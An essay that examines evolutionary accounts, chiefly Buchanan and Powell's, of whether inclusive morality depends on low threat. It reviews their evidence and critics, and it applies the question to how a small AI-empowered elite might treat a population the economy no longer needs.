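# Does inclusive morality depend on low threat? Evolutionary accounts, their evidence, and the case of AI-empowered elites

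## What does it mean to say that moral concern depends on feeling safe?

Human societies differ widely in whose suffering they treat as a moral matter. Some reserve full concern for kin, tribe or nation, while others extend it, at least in law, to foreigners, to people with severe disabilities and in part to animals. Several evolutionary theories attribute some of this variation to perceived danger. They hold that people widen their concern where life is safe and cooperative, and narrow it where outsiders seem to bring violence, disease or competition. If these theories are right, they bear on how a small group would treat its fellow citizens if it controlled machines that did nearly all the work and kept nearly all the order. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical question whether such a group would still care what happens to most people once it neither needed nor feared them.

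It is hard to say how much of the moral concern in safe and prosperous societies was due to safety, because elites in those societies have usually also relied on other people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. This uncertainty weakens the hope, drawn from those societies and a quick reading of the theories, that an elite without fear should have room for generosity.

### Whose interests count

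The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts as mattering for their own sake. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) credits the image of an expanding circle to the historian William Lecky, who in 1869 wondered why people of different periods judged the same event, such as gladiators killing each other for sport, so differently. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the image in 1981, arguing that altruism began with helping family and that reasoning has since extended it far beyond them.

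The moral circle is a rough picture. Anthis and Paez describe something closer to a gradient with several dimensions, running from the wish to harm a being to extreme altruism. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people in many places care less about their dead ancestors than they once did, that more concern for one group may do little for another, and that nothing guarantees the circle will grow. So anyone who claims that safety widens the circle needs to specify which groups receive more concern.

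The words "for their own sake" also matter. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell call a morality inclusive ("inclusivist", in their spelling) if it does not restrict moral standing by race, nationality, species or any other group membership, and does not grant outsiders standing only because doing so is useful. By this definition, a king who protects foreign merchants for the sake of the customs revenue is not practising inclusive morality, however well the merchants live. He is practising strategic reciprocity, which gives others standing because they can help or harm you. Subject-centred morality instead gives them standing because of what they are (persons, say, or creatures that can suffer), whatever they can do for you. An exclusive morality confines full standing to one's own group.

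Morality can be exclusive without hatred. Buchanan and Powell point out that people trust, help and feel for members of their own group more readily than they do outsiders, and that this favouritism produces serious discrimination even where nobody is hostile. Cultures also vary more in how much they dislike outsiders than in how much they favour insiders. This matters for any argument from safety, because security might remove the hostility but leave the favouritism, and outsiders would then meet indifference.

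An outgroup is any set of people whom a group sees as not its own. Foreigners are the standard case, but outgroups can also exist within a single society, because culture can redraw group boundaries almost anywhere. Rich and poor citizens can be outgroups to each other even when they share a language and nationality, and so would the elite in the opening question and its compatriots.

### Attitudes, behaviour and legal standing

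"Care" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what people believe and feel about others (attitudes), what they do (behaviour), or the rights and protections that the law grants and officials enforce (legal standing). Lawyers use "legal standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a case, but here it means those rights and protections. Attitudes, behaviour and legal standing often change without the others changing.

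The treatment of animals shows how much beliefs, behavior and law can differ. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 to 6% since 1999. This is a little less inconsistent than it looks, since someone can believe that a pig feels pain without believing that its pain matters much. Buchanan and Powell note that developed countries have widely banned blood sports, punished cruelty and restricted experiments on great apes, while their citizens went on eating meat.

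Race in the United States presents a different mismatch, in which law and professed principle have moved further toward equality than feelings have. Buchanan and Powell draw on psychological reviews that find near universal endorsement of racial equality as a principle, and Americans have written that principle into costly anti-discrimination law. Yet implicit prejudice remains pervasive, and some parts of the population still hold openly racist attitudes.

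People's behaviour can also differ from their attitudes. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* describes John, who gives no weight to animals' interests but is vegan because he thinks cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and Mary, who believes animals matter but eats them because changing her diet is too much effort. If we define moral circles by attitudes, Mary's includes animals and John's doesn't, and defining them by behaviour reverses this. An elite could likewise feed and house everyone to prevent unrest, or sincerely believe in human dignity but never spend the money to support people.

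The John of this story is reliable only as long as his theory about cruelty holds up, and any benefit that people give for strategic reasons is similarly fragile. Attitudes are therefore worth knowing even where behaviour is what feeds people. According to the same post, attitudes matter mainly in those who make the decisions. In a democracy these may be ordinary people, but elsewhere they may be a small elite. Where they are, we can learn rather little about how that elite will act from surveys of the general public, which provide much of the psychological evidence on threat.

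### Why "evolved" does not mean "fixed"

Evolutionary accounts of morality often provoke the suspicion that they make prejudice inevitable. The suspicion rests on a misunderstanding of what an adaptation is.

When individuals differ in a trait that they can pass on and that affects how many surviving offspring they have, the more successful variants become common over generations. Biologists call a trait with this history an adaptation. Buchanan and Powell stress that the term is strictly backward-looking. It describes how the trait spread in the ancestral environment, the conditions under which human social psychology evolved, and implies nothing about whether the trait benefits its owner today. We can also know that a trait is an adaptation without knowing its purpose. Palaeontologists agree that the bony plates of *Stegosaurus* look like an adaptation but disagree about whether they served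 for defence, for regulating heat or for display.

An adaptation can also be a flexible response. Sultan (2017), in *Developmental plasticity*, describes how the same genes can produce different traits under different conditions. Buchanan and Powell use the example of water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while they are developing. This armour protects them from being eaten, but it takes energy to grow and slows them down, so it is a disadvantage in ponds without predators. Natural selection therefore favoured fleas that grow armour only when they detect predators.

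*Adaptive developmental plasticity* (Nettle and Bateson, 2015) defines developmental plasticity as a lasting change in an individual's traits caused by a specific input during development. The plasticity is adaptive only if selection has favoured the tendency to respond to that input in that way. Lead in a child's blood, for example, can lower intelligence for life, but nobody supposes that selection favoured that response. A claim of adaptive plasticity therefore needs evidence about past selection as well as proof that people react to their surroundings.

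Buchanan and Powell propose, also in the article *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), that exclusive morality is like the flea's armour, a defence that has drawbacks and develops in response to signs of danger, in this case from outgroups. Whether or not they are right, the analogy shows that a morality can be a product of evolution and still differ a great deal from one environment to the next. It does not imply that morality can take any form. The flea has only a small range of possible bodies, and it cannot decide to grow armour.

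The scent of a predator is enough to make the flea grow armour, even if no predator is there. In humans, a threat cue is likewise a sign that outsiders bring violence, disease, competition or disruption of norms, and the sign may be false. People pick up many of their beliefs about other groups from hearsay, so a secure population can stop feeling safe if someone persuades it that it is besieged. The flea's armour depends on what happens while it develops, whereas much of the worry about threat concerns adults who turn against a minority after an attack or a factory closure, and who may later change their minds. Such changes in adults show a kind of flexibility, but not necessarily the kind Nettle and Bateson define.

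### Threat, usefulness and power

Arguments about safety and moral concern tend to conflate threat, usefulness and power, which are three different facts about a relationship between two groups. Threat is whether the first group fears the second. Usefulness is whether the first group needs the second for its labour, taxes, trade or military service. Power is whether the second group can compel the first by voting, striking, suing, rioting or fighting.

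Being feared, being needed and being able to exert pressure are different things. Nobody fears a nursing home resident with advanced dementia, no employer needs her, and she cannot strike, sue or organise a protest. The nurses who look after her are needed and could shut the home down by walking out, but few people would describe them as a threat. Asylum seekers in a nearby hostel are not allowed to work or vote, yet some of their neighbours are afraid of them.

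The resident would have no standing if standing depended only on usefulness and power. Yet many countries spend heavily on the legal rights of elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities, even under economic strain. Buchanan and Powell take this as evidence that subject-centred morality is real and affects what governments do. I think they are right that this spending is hard to explain as a bargain with the people who benefit, but it is easier to explain as a bargain with others. The resident has children who vote, and most taxpayers expect to be old themselves one day. Her case shows that a person can keep her standing without any leverage of her own, but not that she would keep it if nobody who cared about her had leverage either.

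Fear also needs to be separated from power because a group's weakness can affect generosity towards it in opposite ways. On a threat-based account, weakness should make generosity easier because the group is less frightening, whereas on a strategic account it removes a reason to be generous. As Buchanan and Powell read him, the philosopher Philip Kitcher relies on strategic reasoning when he argues that gross inequality cannot last because technology increasingly gives the poor and oppressed the means of violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell reply that the burdens of the global order fall mostly on the worst-off themselves, and that exploited groups often cannot make life unpleasant enough for their exploiters to force a change. If they are right, weak groups have been common in history and have often not been treated kindly, which is a problem for the view that the absence of danger is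 enough to produce moral concern.

Threat also covers more than the fear of being attacked. *How the Moral Community Evolves* (Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan, 2021) describes a tendency to deny moral standing to beings that arouse disgust or fear. A group that poses no military threat can therefore still be denied moral standing, for instance because others associate it with dirt or infection.

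### Elites that AI empowers, and people the economy does not need

In this report, an AI-empowered elite is a small group that controls AI systems able to replace most workers, officials and security forces. A superfluous population is a group of people whose labour, taxes and military service the economy and the state no longer need. "Superfluous" describes their economic position, not their worth.

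Both definitions reflect the ways states now depend on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states' historical dependence on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service has done much to keep governments responsive. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police and army, and those people sometimes refuse orders. If machines replaced workers, most people would lose their usefulness, and if machines also replaced the police, people would have less power, including less ability to revolt as a last resort. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that control might pass to the AI systems themselves, but the case considered here is one in which some humans keep it.

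This future is possible, but no existing society is like this. People now discuss it seriously partly because some of those building the technology do. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a small group could come to control government policy while ordinary citizens lost their economic leverage. Fortune (2026) reported that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power already concentrating in his industry.

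The definitions state that the population is no longer useful and imply that it has lost much of its power, but they don't specify the level of threat. An elite with automated police might feel entirely secure, or it might feel threatened by millions of idle and resentful people, regardless of what those people could actually do.

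## How could evolution have made moral concern depend on threat?

Buchanan and Powell developed their theory partly to answer writers who think evolution has left people unable to care much about strangers. They accept much of the violent history behind that view but draw a different conclusion. In *Précis of the Evolution of Moral Progress* (2019), they call their theory "biocultural" because it combines evolved psychology with cultural norms and beliefs. They hold that the interaction between the two can advance, impede or reverse moral progress.

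### Why natural selection seemed to favour tribalism

On the standard evolutionary account, as Buchanan and Powell present it, human morality developed among small, scattered bands of hunter-gatherers. Around 400,000 years ago, people began to hunt large and dangerous animals such as mammoths with little more than stone-tipped wooden spears. These hunts required many people, who would not join the next one if one strong man kept all the meat. Bands that shared the meat and punished bullies and shirkers therefore ate better. They also fought better, because the same cooperation helped them attack rival bands.

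But punishing a shirker puts the punisher at a disadvantage, while everyone in the band benefits. Some theorists argue that selection can favour punishers only if bands with many of them regularly displace bands with few, which would require frequent and deadly conflict. Under those conditions, a band that treated its rivals as well as its own members would have lost ground to them, so the morality that evolved would have covered only members.

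There is little direct evidence of early warfare. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that archaeologists have found no cave paintings of battles and no skeletons with embedded spear points from the period when morality probably emerged. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly dates true warfare to the rise of agriculture. Buchanan and Powell still think that conflict between groups shaped morality, largely because people in very different cultures favour their own group and children start doing so at around three. This inference is reasonable, but it uses present-day psychology as evidence for the past conflict that is supposed to explain that psychology.

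Buchanan and Powell use the name "evoconservatives" for writers who conclude from this history that a morality for all humanity is too demanding. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, for instance, argue against founding international law on cosmopolitan principles because we should not expect people to be altruistic toward those who are physically and culturally distant. Buchanan and Powell reply that institutions can treat strangers decently even if nobody loves those strangers. A taxpayer, for example, can help fund a hospital abroad without feeling anything for its patients.

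### Concern for those who cannot repay it

The standard account, that morality evolved to make cooperation work, fits strategic reciprocity well. If this is right, we would expect cooperators to grant moral standing only to one another, though they would not have to calculate consciously. Anyone who could neither contribute to the group nor disrupt it would have no standing, whether a foreigner or a severely disabled member of the group.

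Subject-centred morality is Buchanan and Powell's main evidence against the idea that people are tribal by fixed nature, because if many people protect beings who will never repay them, strategy can't be the whole of their morality. Animals are the clearest case. Early human groups depended on animals for meat, skins and labour, and a band that spared them on moral grounds would have gone hungry, unlike its rivals. Exploiting animals without restraint would still be profitable today, yet developed countries, as Buchanan and Powell point out, bear considerable costs to enforce animal protection laws and to reduce the pain and fear of livestock at slaughter.

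Human rights also fit poorly with strategic reciprocity. Some treaties ground these rights in human dignity, and some philosophers ground them instead in the capacity to give and respond to reasons. Neither dignity nor this capacity depends on what a person can do for others or which group he belongs to. Buchanan and Powell also cite figures suggesting that nearly half of people worldwide help strangers. These figures are weaker evidence, since the stranger may well be a neighbour or a compatriot.

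One way to reconcile these facts with fixed tribalism is to say that the moral circle has grown only because the circle of cooperation has grown. Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, objects that this cannot account for concern about animals that will never be our partners, or for rights that people hold whether or not they can cooperate. Another is to say that empathy, which evolved for members of the same small band, misfires now that television shows us starving strangers as vividly as if they lived next door. But closeness does not guarantee compassion. Buchanan and Powell note that killers in the Rwandan genocide murdered most of their victims within arm's reach, and that many of these victims were neighbours.

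Inclusive morality might also be a by-product of general abilities, such as reasoning, that evolved for other purposes. Buchanan and Powell object that people had those abilities for tens of thousands of years before significant numbers of them condemned slavery or cruelty to animals. They grant that an ability can go unused until the surroundings change, so anyone who holds the by-product view needs to explain what changed. A large part of Buchanan and Powell's own explanation is that life became less dangerous.

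The existence of subject-centred morality refutes the strong claim that people can care only about their own group. But to show that threat determines how far their concern extends, Buchanan and Powell also need to explain how a flexible morality works.

### Armour that grows only when needed

Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders to a water flea's armour, which is worth having only where there are predators. They argue that hostility protected people from raids, exploitation and infection, but that it also deprived them of trade, marriage partners and allies and could lead to mutually destructive fights.

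A conditional response can evolve only if conditions vary. If danger were constant, a permanent defence would work just as well, with no need to detect threats. Buchanan and Powell therefore need evidence that ancestral groups sometimes gained by getting along with each other. They point to long-distance trade, marriage between groups and military alliances, which could hardly have lasted if people had met every stranger with fear and hostility. Buchanan later went further, arguing that there was no single ancestral environment and that the pressure towards tribalism varied between places and periods. Groups that could adjust would have done better than groups that were always hostile.

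Comparing our closest relatives, chimpanzees and bonobos, suggests how much surroundings might matter. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, raid neighbouring groups and kill their members. Bonobos have plentiful food that stays in one place, and their groups get along fairly peacefully. But bonobos also have smaller teeth and shorter faces, traits that are common in domesticated animals and seem to accompany selection against aggression. Buchanan and Powell conclude from this that bonobos' peacefulness evolved after they split from chimpanzees. Bonobos are therefore evidence that abundance can favour tolerance over many generations, but not that one animal or person can switch between tolerance and hostility as conditions change.

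Buchanan and Powell call the human mechanism a "toggle", but they concede that the analogy is rough. A dial is a better analogy, because moralities can be more or less inclusive. They can also be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others. For example, a town might welcome refugee children into its schools and still fight the opening of a hostel for their parents.

The relevant cues are signs that, in the past, reliably went with attack, exploitation, competition or disease from other groups. In both the book and *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress*, Buchanan and Powell describe people as detecting these cues during development. Unlike fleas, people can also learn of a danger from one another, which spares them potentially fatal trial and error but also lets them pick up other people's mistakes. For example, a child can grow up wrongly certain that the people across the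 river are thieves without ever having met one of them. Buchanan and Powell admit that it is unknown how such beliefs and experiences produce a lasting moral outlook. They claim only that more cues of threat make an exclusive outlook more likely.

Buchanan and Powell also admit that they may be wrong about the evolutionary history. Perhaps the earliest humans lived in tiny family groups and would help anyone they met, since anyone they met was probably kin. People would then have learned from their culture to discriminate once groups grew and began to compete. Either way, they argue, people today would be capable of both inclusion and exclusion, and this is enough to answer the evoconservatives. But this claim is much weaker than the one critics dispute, that selection produced a response specifically to threat. If people are merely flexible, threat is one influence among many, and removing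 it might change little.

### What made the ancestral world harsh

Buchanan and Powell describe three conditions that would commonly have favoured exclusive morality. One was severe competition for resources among scattered groups that produced so little that sharing with outsiders risked leaving them without enough for themselves.

Another was the lack of institutions, such as markets and security arrangements, that would have let groups cooperate peacefully. Hunter-gatherers had effective ways to stop powerful individuals from exploiting others within the band, but nothing comparable between bands. A robbed traveller had no court to go to, and a trader had little assurance that the other side would keep its word.

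The last condition was a high risk of parasites, a term Buchanan and Powell also apply to people. Strangers could carry infections to which a band had little or no immunity. They could also be "social parasites", newcomers who might take a share without contributing, or who did not know or respect the band's norms and so weakened its cooperation. Buchanan and Powell take the link between disease and hostility to outsiders from the researchers Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, and extend it to other kinds of threat.

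Only some of this is threat in the ordinary sense. The lack of markets is more a missing opportunity than a danger, and Buchanan and Powell think that opportunities matter, partly because of experiments in which people from market societies shared money more fairly with strangers. In their theory, inclusion becomes more likely where outsiders are not dangerous and people also have something to gain from dealing with them, so it depends on both low threat and what the previous section called usefulness.

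The social parasite, on the other hand, may be unable to hurt anyone. He counts as a threat because he consumes without producing or lives by different rules. Weak and dependent people can therefore still seem threatening.

### Why false alarms can pay

Buchanan and Powell argue that an alarm about strangers may have been a good design even if it often went off for no reason, because missing a real enemy was much more dangerous than seeing a false one. Someone who wrongly took an enemy for a friend could lose his life or bring a disease home to the whole band, whereas wrongly taking a stranger for an enemy meant losing a chance to trade or make a friend.

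Buchanan and Powell make this argument in words, but a little arithmetic makes it more exact. Let p be the probability that a stranger is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm (lost cooperation) and M the cost of a missed threat. If you treat every stranger as dangerous, you pay F whenever one is harmless, so your average cost is (1 − p) × F. If you treat every stranger as safe, you pay M whenever one is dangerous, so your average cost is p × M. Suspicion is the cheaper policy when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

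p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that F is 5 and M is 100. These numbers are illustrative and are not Buchanan and Powell's. The threshold is then 5/105, or about 5%. Now suppose that a hundred strangers approach a band's camp over the years and six are dangerous. The band loses 94 × 5 = 470 if it turns them all away and 6 × 100 = 600 if it welcomes them all. It does better to turn everyone away, even though 94 of its 100 alarms are false.

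Buchanan and Powell connect this with two habits of thought. The psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that very young children sort people into groups and assume that the members of each group share a hidden essence that governs their behaviour. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes how people who see one member of another group act violently come to expect violence from all of them. They do not generalise in the same way from a kind act. Buchanan and Powell argue that if this were just a side effect of sorting living things into kinds, people would generalise from kindness too. The asymmetry makes more sense if missing a threat was the more harmful mistake.

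The threshold rises when missed threats do less harm or cooperation becomes more valuable. Police and medicine reduce M, while trade increases F. If both were 50, suspicion would be worthwhile only toward strangers who were more likely than not to be dangerous. If a group has nothing to gain from outsiders, F and the threshold are both zero, so even the slightest danger is a reason to keep them out. Such a group could therefore find suspicion worthwhile even if it had less to fear from outsiders than ever before.

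The formula is limited as an account of morality because it covers only caution, and people can be cautious about someone without denying that his suffering matters. A doctor who isolates a patient with a deadly infection protects others from him while trying to save his life. Buchanan and Powell's theory must also explain how wariness leads to the loss of moral standing, and they attribute this step to emotions such as fear, anger and disgust. The harms that mattered to selection were also losses of surviving offspring under ancestral conditions, which need not match the harm suspicion does to people now.

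### Inclusive morality as a luxury good

Buchanan and Powell conclude from this model that inclusive morality is a luxury good. They use the economic term loosely, to mean that inclusive morality is likely to become widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral environment. The claim is about whole populations, so a poor family in a war zone may still take in a stranger. But it implies that few societies in that position will give the stranger legal rights and enforce them.

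Buchanan and Powell's historical evidence is mainly about timing. Widespread condemnation of slavery and legal protection for animals are recent, and they roughly coincided with the great gains in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. They add that hostility to outsiders tends to increase in recessions, in failed states and during epidemics. Researchers can test these claims about worsening conditions more directly than a correlation spread over two centuries.

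The vegetarianism of some Jains, Hindus and Buddhists is an obvious counterexample, because it predates modern prosperity. Buchanan and Powell answer that it is unclear whether these traditions value animals for their own sake, since people may avoid meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation. They add that general legal reform came later and seems to have begun mainly in rich, secure societies. Their point about law is fair, but their point about motives is tentative, and to be convincing it would need evidence of what vegetarians in these traditions believed.

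Even where prosperity and inclusion go together, it is hard to tell which causes which. Buchanan and Powell think each causes the other. In their account, insecurity leads people to exclude outsiders, and groups that do this fight and refuse to trade, which makes everyone poorer and less secure. Improvements in farming, medicine or government can break the spiral. If they are right, safety and inclusion are correlated partly because inclusion makes people safer, and the effect of safety on inclusion is smaller than the correlation suggests.

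Buchanan later shifted the emphasis from danger to surplus. He argues that humans became so good at reshaping their surroundings that their morality no longer had to help them leave more surviving offspring. This "surplus reproductive success", as he calls it, made room for inclusive morality but did not in itself give people a reason to adopt it. Buchanan adds that people could use the opportunity only once other things were in place, including mass literacy and a culture in which people expected to give one another reasons.

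Buchanan and Powell's second hypothesis is that gains in inclusion erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have.

### Leaders with an interest in fear

Buchanan and Powell's third hypothesis is that ordinary mental biases and bad practices for spreading information can together lead people to believe in threats that do not exist, especially when powerful people benefit from the belief. They argue that such leaders can either make the world dangerous, for instance by starting a conflict that destroys trade and public health, or convince people that it is dangerous without changing it.

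A false belief of this kind can become true because people act on it. If one group wrongly thinks that another is hostile and arms against it, the other may take the weapons as proof of hostility and arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that this can happen even when the first group arms only to defend itself. Something similar happens when a majority forces a minority into squalid housing and then cites the resulting disease and crime as grounds for keeping the minority there.

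Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told schoolteachers in Nazi Germany to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Nazi propaganda also depicted Jews as bacteria and plague-carrying rats, and Rwandan propagandists later called Tutsis cockroaches. Such images arouse disgust and fear of infection, and they present the victims as having no claim to human treatment. Buchanan and Powell take them as evidence of inclusive morality, because if people didn't already think that others deserved consideration simply for being human, nobody would need to persuade them that some human beings were vermin.

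Leaders may share the fear that they spread. Before the Second World War, many nationalists in Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations were in a struggle whose losers would be subjugated or wiped out. Striking before a rival grows strong is rational for someone who believes this. When their governments acted on the belief, they wrecked the institutions that had supported peaceful cooperation and made the world more like the one the nationalists had imagined.

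The eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries directed similar fears at people within the same society. Many eugenicists believed that poverty, crime and drunkenness came from inherited defects, that people with these defects were having too many children, and that charity and welfare made the problem worse. They compared such people to sewage in the public water supply and calculated what generations of "defectives" would cost. Some predicted that society would return to scarcity unless it stopped supporting "useless eaters".

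Most of the people they described in this way were in no position to attack anyone. Eugenicists portrayed these people's dependence as a danger by multiplying the cost of supporting them over many future generations. This matters for any population that comes to live on public support because the economy no longer needs its labour. Their weakness may make them less frightening as rioters, but it doesn't protect them from being called parasites. Buchanan argues that ideologies direct tribal responses at fellow citizens in this way when groups within a society compete for power and wealth.

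### What safety leaves undecided

Buchanan and Powell insist that favourable conditions such as safety make inclusive morality possible but not inevitable. They see every reason to think that people would mostly have treated outsiders according to strategic self-interest, even where those outsiders posed little threat. Even without hostility, not trusting someone is close to actively distrusting them.

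Norms can also outlast the dangers that produced them. Buchanan and Powell give the example of honour culture in the American South. Livestock herders from lawless regions settled much of the area, and in places without effective police, a reputation for violent retaliation helps deter thieves. Southern honour culture has been slow to change, although arguably ill-suited to twentieth-century America. People may take a long time to respond to safety if they, or even their great-grandparents, grew up under threat.

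The British movement to abolish slavery shows that much work may remain even when conditions are favourable. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, Britain was richer and safer than ever before, yet many of its people still supported slavery or ignored it. Opponents of emancipation appealed to threat as well as racism, predicting economic ruin and violence by freed slaves against their former masters.

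Abolitionists responded by organising speaking tours and paying for publications in which formerly enslaved Africans showed by their own example that they could reason as well as anyone. They placed artists on slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions below deck, then distributed copies of the drawings widely. They also gave clergymen ready-made sermons. Printing and a recent rise in literacy let the campaign reach a large public, which was free to discuss it and had a government that responded to public opinion.

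This is good evidence that safety is not enough, but weaker evidence that it was necessary, because prosperity, literacy, a free press and responsive government were also present, and a single case cannot separate their effects. Enslaved people lacked standing even though their labour was extremely valuable, because the people who profited from it could take it by force and had no need to offer them rights in return. The campaign worked by persuading people who were not enslaved and who could put pressure on Parliament. If Parliament had been able to ignore them, the drawings and sermons might have persuaded many people without changing the law.

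## Is there really an evolved switch, or do people simply learn whom to trust?

After a raid, a village posts guards and stops feeding travellers. The villagers may have an evolved tendency to respond this way to attacks by strangers. They may instead have learned from the raid, as they would from any painful experience, or reasoned that hospitality was now too risky. All three explanations predict that danger makes people less welcoming, so we cannot tell from evidence that it does whether Buchanan and Powell are right about the cause.

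### Generosity and hostility evolving together

The best-known rival account is a computer simulation published in 2007 by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles. They wanted to explain "parochial altruism", which is generosity within a group combined with hostility between groups. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann 2016) traces the idea that the two evolved together back to Darwin. Parochial altruism is puzzling because selection should have weeded out both traits. Helpers are at a disadvantage to group members who don't help, and people who pick fights with neighbours risk injury and lose the chance to trade.

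*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* simulates people who inherit two independent traits, which it describes as preferences. Altruists make personal sacrifices to produce something that benefits their whole group. Parochial people avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke conflict, while tolerant people do neither. An altruist can be parochial or tolerant, and so can a non-altruist. When two groups meet, tolerant members can benefit, but enough parochial members will turn the encounter hostile. If war follows, only the parochial altruists fight, and the side with more of them tends to win. The winners' descendants then take over the losers' territory.

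Choi and Bowles ran the simulation under conditions they thought resembled the end of the last ice age and the millennia after it. Neither parochialism nor altruism could spread alone, but they could spread together, because parochialism led to wars that groups with many parochial altruists won. The populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In one, parochial altruists were common and war was frequent. In the other, most people were tolerant but not altruistic, and there was little war.

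In the peaceful state, individuals get along with outsiders well enough to profit from them but make few sacrifices for anybody, so safety does not produce generosity there. This result concerns inherited traits over many generations in a simplified world, and it does not show that living people become selfish in peacetime. Still, it means that one can accept a violent origin for morality without concluding that peace would make people kind.

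The model also contains no switch, because its people stay parochial or tolerant for life, whatever happens to them. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, points out that Buchanan and Powell endorse Bowles's view that morality evolved through war. Buchanan and Powell therefore also have to explain why selection would have favoured hostility that varies with circumstances.

Some evidence for a variable response comes from other apes. In *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear how parochial altruism evolved, but they review evidence that chimpanzees cooperate and stick together when another group threatens them. This change happens within an animal's lifetime, unlike the contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos. But solidarity within the group could increase without any change in how the group regards outsiders.

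Researchers have looked for the combination among people in Northern Ireland. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, which reports field experiments around sectarian riots, uses models like Choi and Bowles's to predict that, during conflict, more altruism towards one's own group should go with less towards the other. Even if people behave this way, they may have learned to. An earlier report from Northern Ireland, *Cooperation and conflict*, notes that the cooperation that researchers observe need not be altruism in the strict evolutionary sense, which requires that helping reduce the helper's lifetime reproductive success.

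### When hardship makes neighbours valuable

The anthropologist Anne Pisor and the primatologist Martin Surbeck argued in 2019 that research on the origins of war and peace had neglected the range of behaviour between the two. They suggested that a primate could gain food, mates and the chance to change groups by tolerating members of another group. Humans vary especially widely in how they treat other groups. Pisor and Surbeck suggest that this has to do with foragers' food supply, which fluctuated greatly from place to place and year to year. A family whose valley had dried up could survive if the people in the next valley let it hunt there.

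This complicates Buchanan and Powell's claim that scarcity favoured exclusion. Neighbours compete for the same few waterholes if a drought covers a whole region, but if it strikes one valley at a time, each group needs the other and has a reason to stay on good terms. On Pisor and Surbeck's argument, then, usefulness matters at least as much as threat. But their argument explains only strategic tolerance, which gives nobody a reason to welcome neighbours who have nothing to offer, now or later.

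The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue more broadly that people become more tolerant and depend less on their group when they have "existential security," the feeling that they can take survival for granted. In their account, insecurity restores group loyalty and suspicion of outsiders. Their main evidence is a series of surveys in many countries, in which people in richer and safer societies generally express more tolerant values. Inglehart had argued earlier that people form their basic values before adulthood, so a society changes mostly as secure generations replace insecure ones.

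Their thesis resembles the luxury-good hypothesis, but it covers hunger, unemployment and illness that no outsider caused, whereas Buchanan and Powell's threat cues are signs of what other groups might do. If any kind of insecurity is enough to make people less tolerant, better hospitals and pensions could make them more tolerant without changing anything about the outsiders. The surveys cannot show that a special mechanism is responsible, because parents and schools also teach children different things in secure countries than in insecure ones.

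### Could children simply learn it?

Clarke mainly objects that Buchanan and Powell assume too readily that favouritism towards one's own group is innate. They cite its appearance at around age three, but she replies that this is late compared with behaviour that emerges within days or weeks of birth. By three, most children have been raised by close relatives, often in segregated societies, and could have learned that good things usually come from people who look like them. They learn more about rival groups from sermons, sport and the company that adults keep. The fact that the bias exists everywhere doesn't prove much either, because, as Buchanan and Powell themselves say, cooking is also universal and nobody thinks it innate.

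Clarke reports that they admit the case for innateness is not beyond reasonable doubt but find the evidence strongly suggestive. She thinks a habit of preferring genetic explanations leads them to go further than the evidence does.

In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell (2019) accept some of their critics' points but deny that any undermines their core thesis. This is a fair answer if the thesis is only that people are flexible, but it offers less support for the claim that selection produced a response to threat. Buchanan and Powell cite people's tendency to generalise from a stranger's violence but not from his kindness. Ordinary learning could also produce this tendency, since being stabbed does far more harm than a gift does good. They also attribute the greater fairness of people from market societies to norms that spread through culture, which is a kind of learning.

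Sterelny, in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*, agrees with them that human morality is flexible but explains differently how it became so. Clarke draws on his earlier argument that adults organise children's surroundings in ways that make moral development reliable, even if children do not inherit morality genetically. A child of frightened parents might then grow up hostile because they taught her to be, without any built-in response to danger.

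Sterelny also objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who believe that obligations arise from particular relationships. Someone who thinks she owes more to her fellow citizens than to foreigners may still think so when she is perfectly safe. Buchanan and Powell could answer that they are explaining when inclusion spreads, and that their explanation would hold even if inclusion were not progress. But the objection identifies a motive for exclusion that safety would not remove.

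The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, who reviewed the book in 2019, relate its theory to "evoked culture", the idea that surroundings draw out responses already present in the mind. They think it also needs a theory of cultural evolution to explain how norms and institutions spread and accumulate over many generations. Buchanan and Powell reject such theories for neglecting moral reasoning. Brownstein and Kelly reply that researchers who study cultural evolution already treat reasoning as a source of new norms, some of which then spread. They think the success of British abolitionism looks sudden but depended on generations of cultural change, and that a safe decade would not produce the same result in a society without that history.

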